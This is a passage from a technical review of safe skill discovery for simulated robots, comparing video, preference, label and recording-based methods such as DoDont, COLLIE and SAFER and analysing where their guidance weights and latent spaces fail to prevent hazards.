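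In SASD, URSA and the method of Cathomen and colleagues, the robot carries out the policy's actions without this kind of correction. Dalal and colleagues did correct actions, as did Magliano and colleagues, but both groups trained each policy for a single task, without skill codes, so their experiments don't show how many distinct skills would remain after correction.

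## Learning what to avoid from demonstrations and preferences

Lagrange multipliers and safety layers usually need someone to define the hazard first, so they can miss a danger that the robot encounters only during training. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* raises this objection and describes a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. The robot may well stay within every limit on joint speed and contact force, but few people would want a drink delivered that way.

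People can often recognise bad behaviour that they can't define. Researchers have therefore tried to replace hand-written safety formulas with example videos, comparisons between pairs of behaviours, and recordings with the violations marked. These methods require less foresight, but they need labels or footage, and most change the robot's reward without setting any limit on violations.

### Videos of what to do and what not to do

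DoDont, the method in *Do's and Don'ts*, usually starts with four videos of desired behaviour and four of undesired behaviour. Kim and colleagues split the videos into pairs of neighbouring frames, label each pair 1 if it came from a desired video and 0 if it came from an undesired one, and train a classifier to predict the label. For any step from s to s', the classifier gives a score p(s,s') between 0 and 1. The classifier stays fixed while the robot learns its skills.

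DoDont builds on METRA, which limits each step in the latent space of states to a length of 1. Kim and colleagues first tried using the classifier's score as the limit, so that desirable steps could move the embedding further and earn more. However, the policy then received no guidance until the encoder had adapted to the new limits. A simulated quadruped got worse at the start of training and took a long time to recover. They therefore multiplied METRA's reward by the score directly:

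r = w·(φ(s') − φ(s))·z, where w = 2p(s,s').

The guidance weight w multiplies the METRA reward at each step. A step with a score of 0.5 keeps its reward, a step with 0.9 earns 1.8 times as much, and a step with 0.05 earns a tenth as much. The undesired videos mattered. When the researchers raised every score below 0.5 to 0.5, so that the weight could no longer reduce the reward, the quadruped again deteriorated early in training and learned to run much more slowly. The number of videos mattered less, and one of each kind was enough for the robot to learn to run in several directions.

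The videos need no record of actions or rewards, which should make them easier to collect, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that footage of the same robot in the same surroundings is hard to obtain in practice. For a physical robot, someone would also have to film the behaviour that the robot is supposed to avoid. In the simulated running experiments, Kim and colleagues produced the desired videos by training a separate controller on the true task reward for over two million steps, but a designer who can write that reward already has a formula for good behaviour.

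### How well the videos worked

Kim and colleagues introduced a measure called safe state coverage to test whether DoDont avoids dangerous places. They divided the ground into squares one unit wide and ran 48 randomly chosen skills. The score is the number of safe squares visited by any skill minus the number of hazardous squares visited. For Cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves along a line, they used intervals instead of squares. A robot can raise its score by visiting more safe squares, even if it visits just as many hazardous ones.

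In the test, the left half of the world was hazardous and the right half was safe. The desired videos showed the robot moving right, and the undesired ones showed it moving left. METRA spread its skills over both halves, while DoDont covered the safe half and mostly avoided the hazardous one. A hand-written weight of 1 on the safe side and 0 on the hazardous side did even better, so videos seem to offer no advantage when a designer can specify the hazardous area directly.

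Bad movements were harder to define by hand. Kim and colleagues gave Cheetah a reward for running minus a penalty for flipping. Running sometimes triggered the penalty, and the robot didn't learn to run properly. With videos of running, rolling and flipping, DoDont learned to run without the hazardous movements. They also tried adding the classifier's score to METRA's reward instead of multiplying by it. None of the additive versions worked as well in the hazardous-area test, although they accept that careful tuning might make them work as well.

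A later comparison was less favourable to DoDont. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained Cheetah from camera images, on a floor whose colour indicates the robot's position. The robot flipped in over 70% of episodes with METRA and in more than 35% with DoDont. The classifier had learned to use the colour of the floor instead of the robot's posture, so it gave high scores to flips unlike those in the videos. Kim and colleagues knew about this shortcut, and in their own tests of movement they had used plain floors in the videos and given the policy measurements of the robot's state instead of images. In Yang and colleagues' tests with hazardous areas, DoDont kept the quadruped out but not Cheetah.

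Yang and colleagues propose FoG, which replaces the videos with a written description. If the state is a list of numbers, a language model writes the scoring rule. The rule for Cheetah uses the angle of the robot's front tip and counts anything over 90 degrees as a flip. If the state is an image, they use CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to compare each frame with "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally". The guidance weight is 1 if "agent stands normally" fits better and 0 otherwise.

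FoG flipped less often than DoDont and METRA and covered about as much ground. Flips became more common when the researchers raised the lower weight from 0 to 0.5 or 0.8, and when they deliberately corrupted some of the scores. They caution that the foundation model is not guaranteed to give appropriate scores. FoG also scores one state at a time, so it can miss behaviour that is wrong only as a sequence, such as lifting an open bag too quickly.

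### A weight of zero does not forbid anything

Even a perfect classifier would not guarantee that the agent avoids unsafe steps, because a guidance weight of zero only cancels the reward for a step and does not penalize it.

Suppose a skill code tells a robot to travel along a corridor during a 100-step episode. Each step forward on safe ground earns 1. After 20 steps the robot reaches a hazard 10 steps long, with more safe ground beyond it. The weight is 1 on safe ground and 0 in the hazard. The robot can go through the hazard or take a 40-step detour around it, which earns 10 for the forward progress.

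| Route | Reward before the hazard | Reward while passing it | Reward beyond it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the edge | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Go round | 20 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Cross | 20 | 0 | 70 | 90 |

The robot gets the most reward by crossing the hazard. Discounting hardly changes this, since with a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps without reward reduce the value of everything after them by only about 10%. A penalty of λ per hazardous step would reduce the total for crossing to 90 − 10λ. Going round would have a higher total than crossing if λ were above 2. If there were no way round, stopping would have a higher total if λ were above 7. A Lagrange multiplier can rise to these levels if the robot keeps exceeding its limit, but a guidance weight can't go below zero.

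The published tests were unlikely to expose this weakness because their layouts gave the robot little to gain by passing through the hazard. Kim and colleagues made one whole side of the world hazardous, and Yang and colleagues made one side hazardous for Cheetah and one corner hazardous for the quadruped.

A low weight also shrinks negative rewards. METRA normally gives a negative reward when the robot moves against its skill code, but in a hazard with a weight of zero, this penalty disappears. A robot that had reached a wall could return through the hazard without losing reward, then collect the reward for the safe stretch again. Without the weight, this loop would add no reward, because METRA's undiscounted total depends only on where the robot starts and finishes. Neither group reports such a loop, but the formula allows it.

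### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference methods show a person two short clips of the robot and ask which is better. A reward model, a network that scores each state, learns to predict the answers. If the scores in the two clips add up to A and B, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

e^A / (e^A + e^B).

With A = 3 and B = 2, this is about 0.73. If the person chose the second clip, training lowers A and raises B.

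Preference comparisons show which of two behaviours is better but not whether either is acceptable, because a person who sees two dangerous clips still has to pick one. If the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to every state's score also leaves the model's predicted preferences unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine the score at which a state becomes unsafe.

*Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) lets the designer draw that line. Its method, CDP, rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and defines a preferred region of states that score at least β. It divides this region among the skills and rewards each skill for reaching its own part. While exploring, the robot also earns reward for high-scoring states and for places it has rarely visited. The program updates its estimate of the region as people compare more clips.

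In a simulated room with the top right corner as the preferred region, CDP's skills moved towards that corner, while the method it builds on spread its skills over the whole room. A low β allowed skills that ended far from the corner, and a high β crowded them together. On Cheetah, with a preference for moving backwards, the skills' speeds varied most at β = 0.5. These experiments used a formula in place of a person to supply the preferences, and none included a hazard to avoid.

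CDP selects where skills should go, but not how they get there. When the same researchers later tested it in a room with hazardous areas, it found safe destinations but reached some of them by routes that went against the preference for avoiding hazards. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* therefore scores the whole route. It adds the output of the reward model, r̂(s,a), to LSD's discovery reward:

r = α·r̂(s,a) + (φ(s') − φ(s))·z.

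The weight α sets how much the preferences count. The experiments used 0.2, so entering a state that scores a full point lower reduces the policy's reward by only 0.2 per step, and the robot will still enter it if the gain in discovery reward is larger. An extended version gives α to the policy as an input, so the user can choose a more cautious or more varied set of skills after training. With α at zero, the skills resemble LSD's and do not avoid the hazards.

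The robot also explores without guidance before the first comparison, because early clips show too little worth comparing. A physical robot could do a lot of damage during this stage, which lasted 30,000 steps in the simplest test and 150,000 with simulated robots.

### The navigation test

*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* reports its clearest safety result in a circular room with four hazardous areas. After skill discovery, a controller had to reach random goals from random starting points, both outside the hazards. It was rewarded only for reaching the goal and received no information about safety. The table gives averages over nine training runs, with 1,000 goals for evaluation. SMERL first learns to score well on a given reward, here the preferences, and then varies its behaviour.

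| Skills | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human-Aligned Skill Discovery | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD, without preferences | 99.5% | 12.01 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.86 |
| DIAYN, without preferences | 23.9% | 23.9 |

The preferences reduced the cost by 44% compared with LSD, while the robot reached almost as many goals. The controller had no incentive to avoid the hazards, so the improvement must come from the skills. The cost was still 6.7, far from zero. SMERL achieved a lower cost, but its skills covered less of the room and it missed nearly a third of the goals.

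The benefit depends on the number of labeled comparisons. The standard settings for this room specify ten sessions of 128 comparisons, or 1,280 in total. With fewer comparisons, the skills followed the preferences less closely, and with 40 they did about as well as skills learned by LSD, which uses none.

These comparisons also came from a formula. At each step, it adds the robot's distance from the start to the length of its latest move, then subtracts 1 if the robot is in a hazard. A dangerous route can therefore score higher than a safe one. Suppose one 25-step clip includes five steps in a hazard but keeps the robot an average of 0.3 units further from the start than a clip with no hazards. It gains 7.5 for distance and loses 5 for the hazard, so the simulated person prefers it if the moves are equally long. In a second environment, the penalty was raised to 100 per hazardous step. Someone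 still had to choose these penalties, even though the method was meant to avoid defining hazards in advance.

The researchers also tried real human labels, which they supplied themselves. They made 1,400 comparisons in an hour by looking at still images of paths from earlier runs. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to label comparisons during skill discovery. The results were similar to those with the formula but somewhat noisier, which the researchers attribute mainly to this indirect procedure.

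The trial shows that people can supply usable labels quickly when the hazard is a place on a map. It doesn't test the original argument for human oversight, because nobody watched the robot as it learned, so nobody could react to a danger it had just discovered. The images also showed only where the robot went, so they couldn't have revealed awkward handling such as the glass on the humanoid's back.

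### Naming behaviours instead of comparing them

The same researchers changed the form of feedback in Hussonnois et al. (2026). A person watches one clip at a time and either names the kind of behaviour, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. A classifier learns these names, and the skill code includes the category the robot should perform. The robot earns reward when the classifier recognises its behaviour as belonging to that category.

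Labels make better use of people's time than comparisons when there are many kinds of behaviour. Suppose half of all clips are irrelevant and the rest are split evenly among the relevant categories. A label identifies a relevant behaviour half the time, however many categories there are. A comparison about one chosen category is useful only if the first clip belongs to it and the second doesn't. By the paper's formula, this happens about 11% of the time with four relevant categories and 3% with sixteen. *COLLIE*, also from 2026, likewise relies on a small number of human labels.

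The new method changes less for safety. Its designer still adds the learned reward to the discovery reward, and the experiments measure how varied and useful the skills are, not entry into hazards. The label "irrelevant" also covers harmless fidgeting as well as dangerous behaviour. In the robot experiments, the relevant categories were the benchmark's own tasks. Cheetah learned skills that included backflips, much like the flips that DoDont's videos were meant to prevent, so whether a flip counts as desirable depends on who supplies the labels.

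In a trial with human feedback, the researchers again did the labeling themselves, supplying 400 labels in about 20 minutes. These disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time, partly because the researchers often accepted a path that ended just outside the target region. The resulting skills still looked much like those learned from simulated labels. Accepting near misses does little harm when the region is a goal, but if people were equally lenient about the edge of a hazard, the classifier would learn to accept violations.

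### Extracting safer skills from recordings

If a robot has already been in use, its owner may have recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour. Methods that use these recordings extract skills from them instead of discovering skills from scratch, so the variety of skills depends on what was recorded.

Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, argue that leaving out the unsafe recordings can be dangerous. A model trained only on safe actions may still rate an unsafe action as likely, because it has never learned to tell the two apart. SAFER uses both kinds. Its network estimates the probability of each action a in state s, given a safety variable c that it infers from the last few camera images. Apart from a term that regularises c, training increases

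log p(a_safe|s,c) − k·log p(a_unsafe|s,c),

where k is a fixed weight. This makes safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely.

The network also links each action to a point in a latent space, with likely actions near the centre. When the robot learns a new task, its policy chooses a point in this space. SAFER restricts every coordinate to between −η and η, which excludes the unlikely actions. Slack and colleagues prove that some η makes every remaining action safe, but they assume that a safe action always exists and that training has fully succeeded. In the experiments, they estimated η from the recordings and allowed up to 15% of actions to be unsafe.

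In tests on a simulated arm that had to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides, SAFER had the fewest violations and the highest success rate on all six tasks. It was compared with learning from scratch, a variant that used SAFER only to help collect data, and two methods that learned from recordings without separating safe from unsafe actions. During 50,000 training steps, SAFER averaged between 7 and 1,707 violations, depending on the task. A limit of 15% of steps would have allowed 7,500.

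Unlike a guidance weight, the range applies to every action, no matter how much reward lies beyond the hazard, but it can exclude only actions that the network learned from the recordings to treat as unsafe. The method also needs accurate labels and enough examples of failure, and Slack and colleagues note that unsafe data may not exist or may be impossible to simulate.

Safe Skill Planning, introduced in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), checks whole skills before the robot performs them. It compresses short sequences of recorded actions into skill codes and trains a network to predict the risk that performing a skill from the current state will cause a safety violation. The training treats skills that led to a violation as unsafe and all others as unlabelled rather than safe, because recordings usually contain few violations and a skill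 that ended safely may have come close to one.

Before the robot executes each skill, the program samples candidate codes from the policy and keeps those with the lowest predicted risk. It then samples new candidates around them and repeats the process several times. The predictor continues to learn from the outcome of each skill.

The researchers tested Safe Skill Planning on four simulated robots, counting a fall or a blow to the head as a violation. It earned more reward per violation than three other safe learning methods on three of the robots and came second on the fourth, Ant. With only a tenth of the recordings, its reward per violation fell by 57% on Ant and 44% on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

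Violations still occurred throughout training. Zhang and Guo have the robot choose among low-risk candidates, but they set no risk limit above which it must not act. If the safest candidate has a 30% risk of a fall, the robot may still perform it. The predictor also estimates risk only up to the end of the skill, so it can assign a low risk to a skill that leaves the robot unable to avoid a fall during the next one.

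### What each source provides

| Source | What people supply | How training uses it | What limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | A definition of each hazard and a tolerance | As a constraint with a multiplier, or as a check on each action | An average limit with a multiplier; a limit on each step with a working safety layer |
| Video (DoDont) | A few videos of desired and undesired behaviour | As a weight on the discovery reward | None |
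| Preference (CDP and Human-Aligned Skill Discovery) | Hundreds of comparisons or more, plus β or α | To choose target regions, or as an added reward | None on the route |
| Recorded data (SAFER) | Recordings with safe and unsafe actions marked | To restrict the actions available to the policy | An estimated share of unsafe actions, based on the recordings |
| Recorded data (Safe Skill Planning) | Recordings that include some violations | To choose lower-risk skills | None |

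A designer could combine a learned judgement with an enforced limit. For example, the training program could set I(s) = 1 whenever a video classifier's score fell below 0.2, then apply a Lagrange multiplier. Once the multiplier was high enough, the robot would no longer gain from crossing a hazard. But the multiplier would respond only to violations the classifier detected. If the classifier scored Cheetah by the colour of the floor, the recorded violation rate could stay at zero while the robot kept flipping.

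## When distance in the latent space is a poor guide to danger

DoDont and the preference methods each train an extra network to judge behaviour, and a network trained on a few labels can be unreliable. *COLLIE*, by Yao Luan, Ni Mu and colleagues, instead uses the latent space of states that METRA already learns during skill discovery. It treats a new state as dangerous if the state's embedding lies near the embedding of a state that someone has marked as dangerous.

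### Semantic coherence

Inferring danger from nearness works only if nearby embeddings belong to states that people would judge alike. Luan and colleagues call this property semantic coherence. Let g(s) be a person's judgement of state s: 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good. A latent space is semantically coherent if, for every error rate p above zero, there is a distance d above zero such that

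‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ ≤ d implies P(g(s₁) = g(s₂)) ≥ 1 − p.

Two states with close enough embeddings almost certainly should have the same label. This is seldom true of raw descriptions of a robot. A standing robot and a fallen one at the same spot should have different labels, but they may differ only in their tilt and a few joint angles, so the raw distance between them is small.

People label only a few states, so COLLIE cannot impose semantic coherence directly. Luan and colleagues instead observe that consecutive states usually deserve the same label, and they require the embeddings of consecutive states to be at most 1 apart. METRA already has this limit, so COLLIE adds no new condition to the encoder.

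METRA's limit keeps states that are close in time close together in the latent space, but coherence also requires states with different safety labels to stay apart. An encoder that sent every state to the same point would satisfy the limit. METRA's objective spreads embeddings out along the directions in which skills travel, but those directions may not separate safe states from unsafe ones, and a safe state and an unsafe one can even share an embedding.

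### From 40 labels to a weight for every state

During training, COLLIE shows a labeller clips of 20 consecutive states, and the labeller marks each whole clip as bad, neutral or good. Most of the experiments use 40 clips, which give 800 labelled states. For any state s, the program then finds the distance from φ(s) to the nearest bad label (d₀), the nearest neutral label (d₁) and the nearest good label (d₂). A softmax, which turns the three distances into proportions that add up to 1, yields the guidance weight:

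w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

The weight lies between 0 and 2, and the robot's reward for a step is

r = w(s)·(φ(s') − φ(s))·z.

This resembles DoDont's reward, but it needs no trained classifier, and the weight depends only on the state in which the step begins.

A state that lies exactly on a bad label has d₀ = 0. If the nearest neutral and good labels are both one unit away, the weight is (0.37 + 0.74) / (1 + 0.37 + 0.37), or 0.64. If they are both five units away, the weight is 0.02. A person has marked the state as bad in both cases, but the robot keeps nearly two thirds of its discovery reward in the first case.

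The weight therefore becomes very low only deep inside a hazard. One step moves an embedding by at most one unit, so no point in a small hazard is far from its edges. If a robot can cross a hazard in four steps and its edges have neutral and good labels, the weight in the middle is at least 0.32.

The formula also cannot express uncertainty, because a softmax depends only on the differences between distances. A state 100 units from the nearest bad label and 101 from the other two gets the same weight, 0.64, as a state that lies on a bad label with the others one unit away. COLLIE reduces this problem by requesting labels for clips that are far, in the raw state space, from anything already labelled. When Luan and colleagues measured this distance in the latent space instead, they got worse results in a test with four holes, perhaps because the latent space is still poorly developed early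 in training.

The clips come from the robot's own experience, so the robot must enter a hazard before anyone can label it. In the Ant experiments, the robot trained without guidance for 3.2 million steps (2,000 rounds of eight 200-step episodes) before the first labels arrived.

### Results where the hazard is a place

Luan and colleagues used the same safe state coverage score as Kim and colleagues, safe squares visited minus hazardous ones. They also report the safe state ratio, the percentage of visited squares that are safe. The table gives coverage, with the ratio in brackets, averaged over five runs. In most tests, the labels came from a written rule. In Ant North, only the northern quarter of the plane is safe. In Ant Range, the robot must stay inside a circle, and in the Hole tasks it must avoid four circular areas. The version of DoDont in this comparison learned from clips gathered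 during training, not from expert videos.

| Task | METRA | Adapted DoDont | COLLIE | Hand-made weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant North | −1426 (20.4%) | 1307 (93.4%) | 1333 (96.9%) | 1381 (92.6%) |
| Ant Range | −1247 (23.9%) | −428 (36.7%) | 362 (80.9%) | 621 (94.3%) |
| Ant Hole | 1179 (74.7%) | 1132 (83.2%) | 1149 (90.6%) | 1296 (98.9%) |
| Humanoid Hole | 22 (82.3%) | 76 (84.2%) | 81 (90.5%) | 75 (91.2%) |

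COLLIE changed where the robot went. METRA's 20.4% on Ant North is close to the 25% that a robot would score by exploring evenly in all directions, so METRA neither favored nor avoided the hazard. COLLIE's scores imply that its skills visited roughly 1,400 squares, about 44 of them hazardous.

Coverage and safe state ratio can each mislead when read alone. On Ant Hole, METRA had slightly higher coverage than COLLIE, even though a quarter of the squares it visited were in the holes, because it visited more squares overall. DIAYN had a perfect safe state ratio on the same task because it hardly moved, visiting only about four squares.

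Both measures also count a square once, however long the robot stays there, so they can hide how much time it spends in the hazard. In another test, Luan and colleagues ran randomly chosen skills on a task that gave 1 point per step for survival, added the robot's speed, and subtracted 20 points for each step in the hazard. On Ant Range, COLLIE's skills averaged −913. A 200-step episode earns 200 points for survival, so the robot must have spent roughly 55 steps or more in the hazard, over a quarter of its time. Yet fewer than a fifth of the squares it visited during evaluation were hazardous.

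Safety Gym was much harder. A car drove among randomly placed hazards, and even with hand-made weights only 37% of the squares it visited were safe, compared with 28% for METRA. Better labels could not have solved this, since the hand-made weights already represented ideal guidance. A more likely explanation is that crossing a hazard can still increase the car's total reward, as it can under DoDont.

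Whether going round a hazard is better than crossing it depends on the layout. In Ant Hole, each hole is 24 units across and its centre is 20 units from the start. A robot heading straight for the centre can go round the hole with only about 4 extra units of travel, whereas it would lose the reward for 24 units by crossing, so going round is clearly better. After passing a hole, however, the skills continued in their original direction and never turned in behind it. The ground behind the holes stayed unexplored even with hand-made weights, so a later controller would have no practised skill for reaching it.

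### How much the labels and the latent space matter

COLLIE became less reliable with fewer labels. Average coverage on Ant North fell from 1333 with 40 clips to 1036 with 20 and 801 with 10. With 10 clips the standard deviation was 654, so results varied widely between runs.

Luan and colleagues also simulated labelling mistakes by assigning random labels in a band around the edge of the hazard. A band one unit wide reduced coverage on Ant North to 1084 and made almost no difference on Ant Range. This test covers uncertainty about where a hazard begins, but not a mistake deep inside it, where one clip wrongly marked neutral would raise the weight near 20 states. Real labellers did about as well as the written rule on Ant Range, with coverage of 361 against 362, but they were also labelling locations, because they judged paths drawn on a flat map.

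To test the latent space, the researchers replaced METRA's limit with one based on the raw distance between states. Coverage fell from 1333 to 658 on Ant North, and from 216 to 104 on a HalfCheetah task that treated flips as unsafe. They take this as evidence that semantic coherence is important. But the change also makes the robot explore like LSD, which limits embeddings by raw distance. Without guidance, LSD scored 71 on the flipping task and METRA scored 187. That gap of 116 is about as large as the gap of 112 between the two versions of COLLIE, so METRA's better exploration may be enough to explain the flipping result.

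Small differences in these scores mean little. COLLIE phases in its guidance gradually, and the researchers tried four speeds. According to the listed settings, three of them complete the phase-in by the time the first labels arrive, so those three versions should behave alike. Their average coverage on Ant North still ranged from 1121 to 1333. COLLIE's lead of 26 over the adapted DoDont on that task is well within this variation.

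### The last safe step

In the Ant tasks, ground coordinates define the hazards, and the rules don't make a hazard harder to leave than to enter. Falling off a platform, however, is easier than getting back on. The robot can go from the platform to past its edge in one step. The temporal distance from any state to the next is 1, so METRA's limit keeps the embeddings of these two states at most one unit apart.

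Suppose the last safe state is labeled neutral, the first unsafe state is labeled bad, and all good labels are too far away to matter. If the two states' embeddings are one unit apart, the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73, before the fall and 0.27 after it. If they are 0.2 units apart, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The embeddings can be this close when the fall hardly moves the robot in the directions that its skills travel. The guidance then gives almost the same weight to standing on the platform and falling off it.

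The assumption behind COLLIE's latent space is still nearly always right in such an episode. If the episode has 200 states, with one fall and no recovery, 198 of the 199 consecutive pairs share a label, and the only pair that doesn't is the one spanning the fall.

The labelling rule in the experiments reduces the problem, because it marks a whole clip as bad if any state in it is bad. If a clip ends with a fall, the rule also labels the 19 states before it as bad, which gives the robot some warning. But if the robot walks past the same edge without falling, the rule gives similar states neutral labels, which conflict with the bad ones.

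Temporal distance counts the steps on the fastest route to a hazard, whether or not the robot is likely to take it. This can be useful, since a robot one step from the edge of a platform needs more care than one in the middle, but a robot standing still beside the edge gets the same distance as one about to walk over it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) instead trains a model to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state in exactly t steps, for each t up to a fixed horizon. Such a model could assign the standing robot a low probability at every t and the walking robot a high one at t = 1. It learns from all of the agent's past experience, so its estimates reflect what the agent has tended to do and not only what is possible.

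### Hazards that are hard to leave

Temporal distance can differ greatly between the two directions. A robot may fall in one step and need 60 to get up. METRA measures the length of the difference between two embeddings, which is the same both ways, so this length has to respect both limits:

‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ ≤ min(d(s₁,s₂), d(s₂,s₁)),

where d(s₁,s₂) is the number of steps from s₁ to s₂. The fallen and upright states can be at most one unit apart, and the 60 steps needed to get up have no effect. If the robot can never get up, the return distance is infinite and the embeddings still lie side by side. The map can therefore place an irreversible accident as close to safety as an ordinary step.

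Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the METRA paper. They consider it less of a problem in their own test environments, where most movements are about equally easy in both directions, but expect it to be too restrictive in environments where that is not true. More training cannot remove the limitation. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a symmetric distance cannot represent temporal distance exactly when the two directions differ, because it assigns both the same value.

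A quasimetric, a distance that may differ by direction, can do better. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that, in its simplest setting, defines the distance from embedding x to embedding y as the largest amount by which any coordinate of x exceeds the same coordinate of y, or zero if none does. If the upright state is embedded at (1, 0) and the fallen state at (0, 60), the distance from upright to fallen is 1 and the distance back is 60.

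In practice, the distance from one state to another can differ greatly from the distance back. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) splits a learned temporal distance into a symmetric part and a part that depends on direction. The directional part dominates on PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, but the balance varies on other tasks.

Replacing METRA's distance with a quasimetric would not be enough to fix COLLIE, because the fall would still take only one step. The designer would also have to choose which direction of the distance to use in the formula for w(s). A robot that avoids irreversible hazards needs both the distance to a bad label, which shows how close the hazard is, and the distance back from it, which shows how hard the damage is to undo.

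### When the weight changes within one step

The derivation of COLLIE's reward assumes that the weight w varies smoothly. The original problem, like the first version of DoDont, uses w as the limit on each step in the latent space. But w changes with every new batch of labels, which would keep disturbing the encoder. Luan and colleagues therefore define a rescaled embedding φ'(s) = φ(s)/w(s), which restores the limit of 1 and moves the weight into the reward. Kim and colleagues use the same substitution for DoDont without stating a smoothness condition.

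The substitution divides φ(s) by w(s) and φ(s') by w(s'), so it works only if the two weights are nearly equal, which they may not be at the edge of a hazard. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, and the weight is 1 on safe ground and 0.02 in the hazard. A step into the hazard moves the rescaled embedding from 10 to 10.5, which is within the limit of 1. Multiplying by the weights gives original embeddings of 10 and 0.21, a move of 9.79 where the original problem allows at most 1.

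COLLIE's own weights cannot jump this sharply, because each distance in the formula changes by at most 1 per step. But even with the weights of 0.73 and 0.27 from the fall, the original embedding would move from 7.3 to about 2.8, a change of 4.5 where the limit is 0.73. The error also depends on the choice of origin, which should not matter because METRA's reward uses only differences between embeddings. If the rescaled embeddings were 0 and 0.5, the original embedding would move by less than 0.14.

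Near a sharp boundary, then, the robot solves a different problem from the one in the derivation. With a skill code of 1, it earns the full 0.5 for stepping into the hazard, because the weight comes from the safe state where the step begins. It loses only 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01, for stepping back out. A robot that could leave the hazard would therefore gain 0.49 each time it stepped in and out, or about 0.23 with the gentler weights. The formula allows this loop at the boundary, where guidance should be strongest.

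### An error bound for unlimited labels

Luan and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the labels mislead. Choosing the label with the largest share in the softmax is the same as copying the label of the nearest labelled state. A classic result on nearest-neighbour classifiers then gives an error rate of at most

2P* − 1.5(P*)²,

where P* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. If P* is 5%, the bound is about 9.6%.

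The proof assumes that the labelled states are independent samples and that the number with each label grows without limit. COLLIE has 40 clips of consecutive states, which are far from independent, and it selects clips unlike the ones it already has. The bound therefore doesn't apply to COLLIE, even with 400 labels instead of 40.

The bound is also an average over states. If 2% of states are unsafe, a classifier that misses every one of them has an error rate of only 2%. The bound also concerns only which label comes first, not the size of the weight, so the state that lay exactly on a bad label and kept a weight of 0.64 counts as correctly classified.

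### A world model's latent space

The latent space of a world model has a similar problem. A world model is a network that learns to predict how a robot's actions will change its observations, and methods for judging safety from camera images often start from its embeddings. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let users specify a hazard by supplying a picture of it. Its safety filter measures how similar the embedding of the current state is to the embedding of the picture, and overrides any action that would make them too similar.

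The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to stay at least half a metre from the position shown in the picture. When the filter compared the world model's embeddings directly, its false-positive rate was 48%. The reported precision implies that a "positive" is a state judged safe, so the filter judged almost half of the unsafe states to be safe. The car stayed safe in 84% of trials that began in a safe state.

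To fix this, Agrawal and colleagues trained another network, called a failure projector, so that the similarity between two embeddings matched the real distance between the car's positions. With the projector, the false-positive rate fell to 8% and the car stayed safe in 92% of trials. Similarities between raw image embeddings were also ineffective when a real robot arm swept small objects across a table, and the researchers trained a projector for that task on 300 labelled recordings.

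The projector needs many more labels than COLLIE uses. For the car, every training image came with a known position. Agrawal and colleagues list this need for dense labels as a limitation. A designer who has such positions could often write the hazard as a formula, although the projector lets the user choose a new hazard later without retraining.

They also set the similarity threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to ensure that the filter recognises a chosen percentage of failures. COLLIE has no equivalent because its weights never classify a state as off limits. The guarantee covers only the similarity measure, not errors in the filter's learned estimate of how close the car will come to the hazard.

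A latent space can measure danger well but lack the information needed to avoid it. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the filter only the projected embeddings, the car stayed safe in 50% of trials. The projector had kept the car's position but discarded its heading, so the filter could not distinguish driving towards the hazard from driving away from it.

### Motion that returns to its starting pose

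METRA's map can also fail when a movement repeats. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, tried to build a version of METRA around recorded human motions for a simulated humanoid. They described each pose relative to the humanoid's own body. After a full cycle of walking, the body returns to almost the same pose, so the last embedding nearly equals the first. The total reward, (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))·z, is then close to zero, about what the humanoid would earn by standing still.

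Adding the time or the robot's position in the world would distinguish the two poses. But Rho and colleagues found that these additions dominated the latent space, and the policy concentrated on them rather than on meaningful movement. They built their method on DIAYN instead.

*Periodic Skill Discovery* (Park, Cho et al., 2025) independently found that METRA gives the robot no reason to vary its rhythm. Its method arranges states around a circle, so that a movement can return to its starting point without losing its reward. For a gait that repeats every 20 steps, the circle is 10 units across, and states half a cycle apart lie opposite each other. States 5 and 15 steps ahead are both about 7 units from the current state, so distance shows how far apart two states are within the cycle but not how many steps separate them.

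Both papers are about learning to move rather than avoiding hazards, but the same problem would affect labels for dangerous movement. If distance in the latent space mostly reflects position, the nearest labels to a stumbling robot may come from robots that walked safely over the same spot, and the stumble would then be weighted like a safe walk.

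## Dangers that the latent space does not record

A better measure of distance may separate a stumble from a safe walk if their embeddings are close but different, but not if the embeddings are identical. Any rule that uses only the embedding would then give both the same result.

Suppose an encoder keeps a robot's position on the floor and discards everything else. A robot standing at the point (2, 3) has the embedding (2, 3), and so does a robot lying on its back there. The fibre of an embedding is the set of all physical states with that embedding, so this fibre contains every posture the robot can take at that point. If someone labels the standing robot neutral and the fallen one bad, and all good labels are far away, COLLIE's formula gives both states a guidance weight of 0.5. More labels would not separate the two states, because their embeddings are identical. For the same reason,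 no distance threshold is small enough to make them semantically coherent.

### Safety filters that use embeddings

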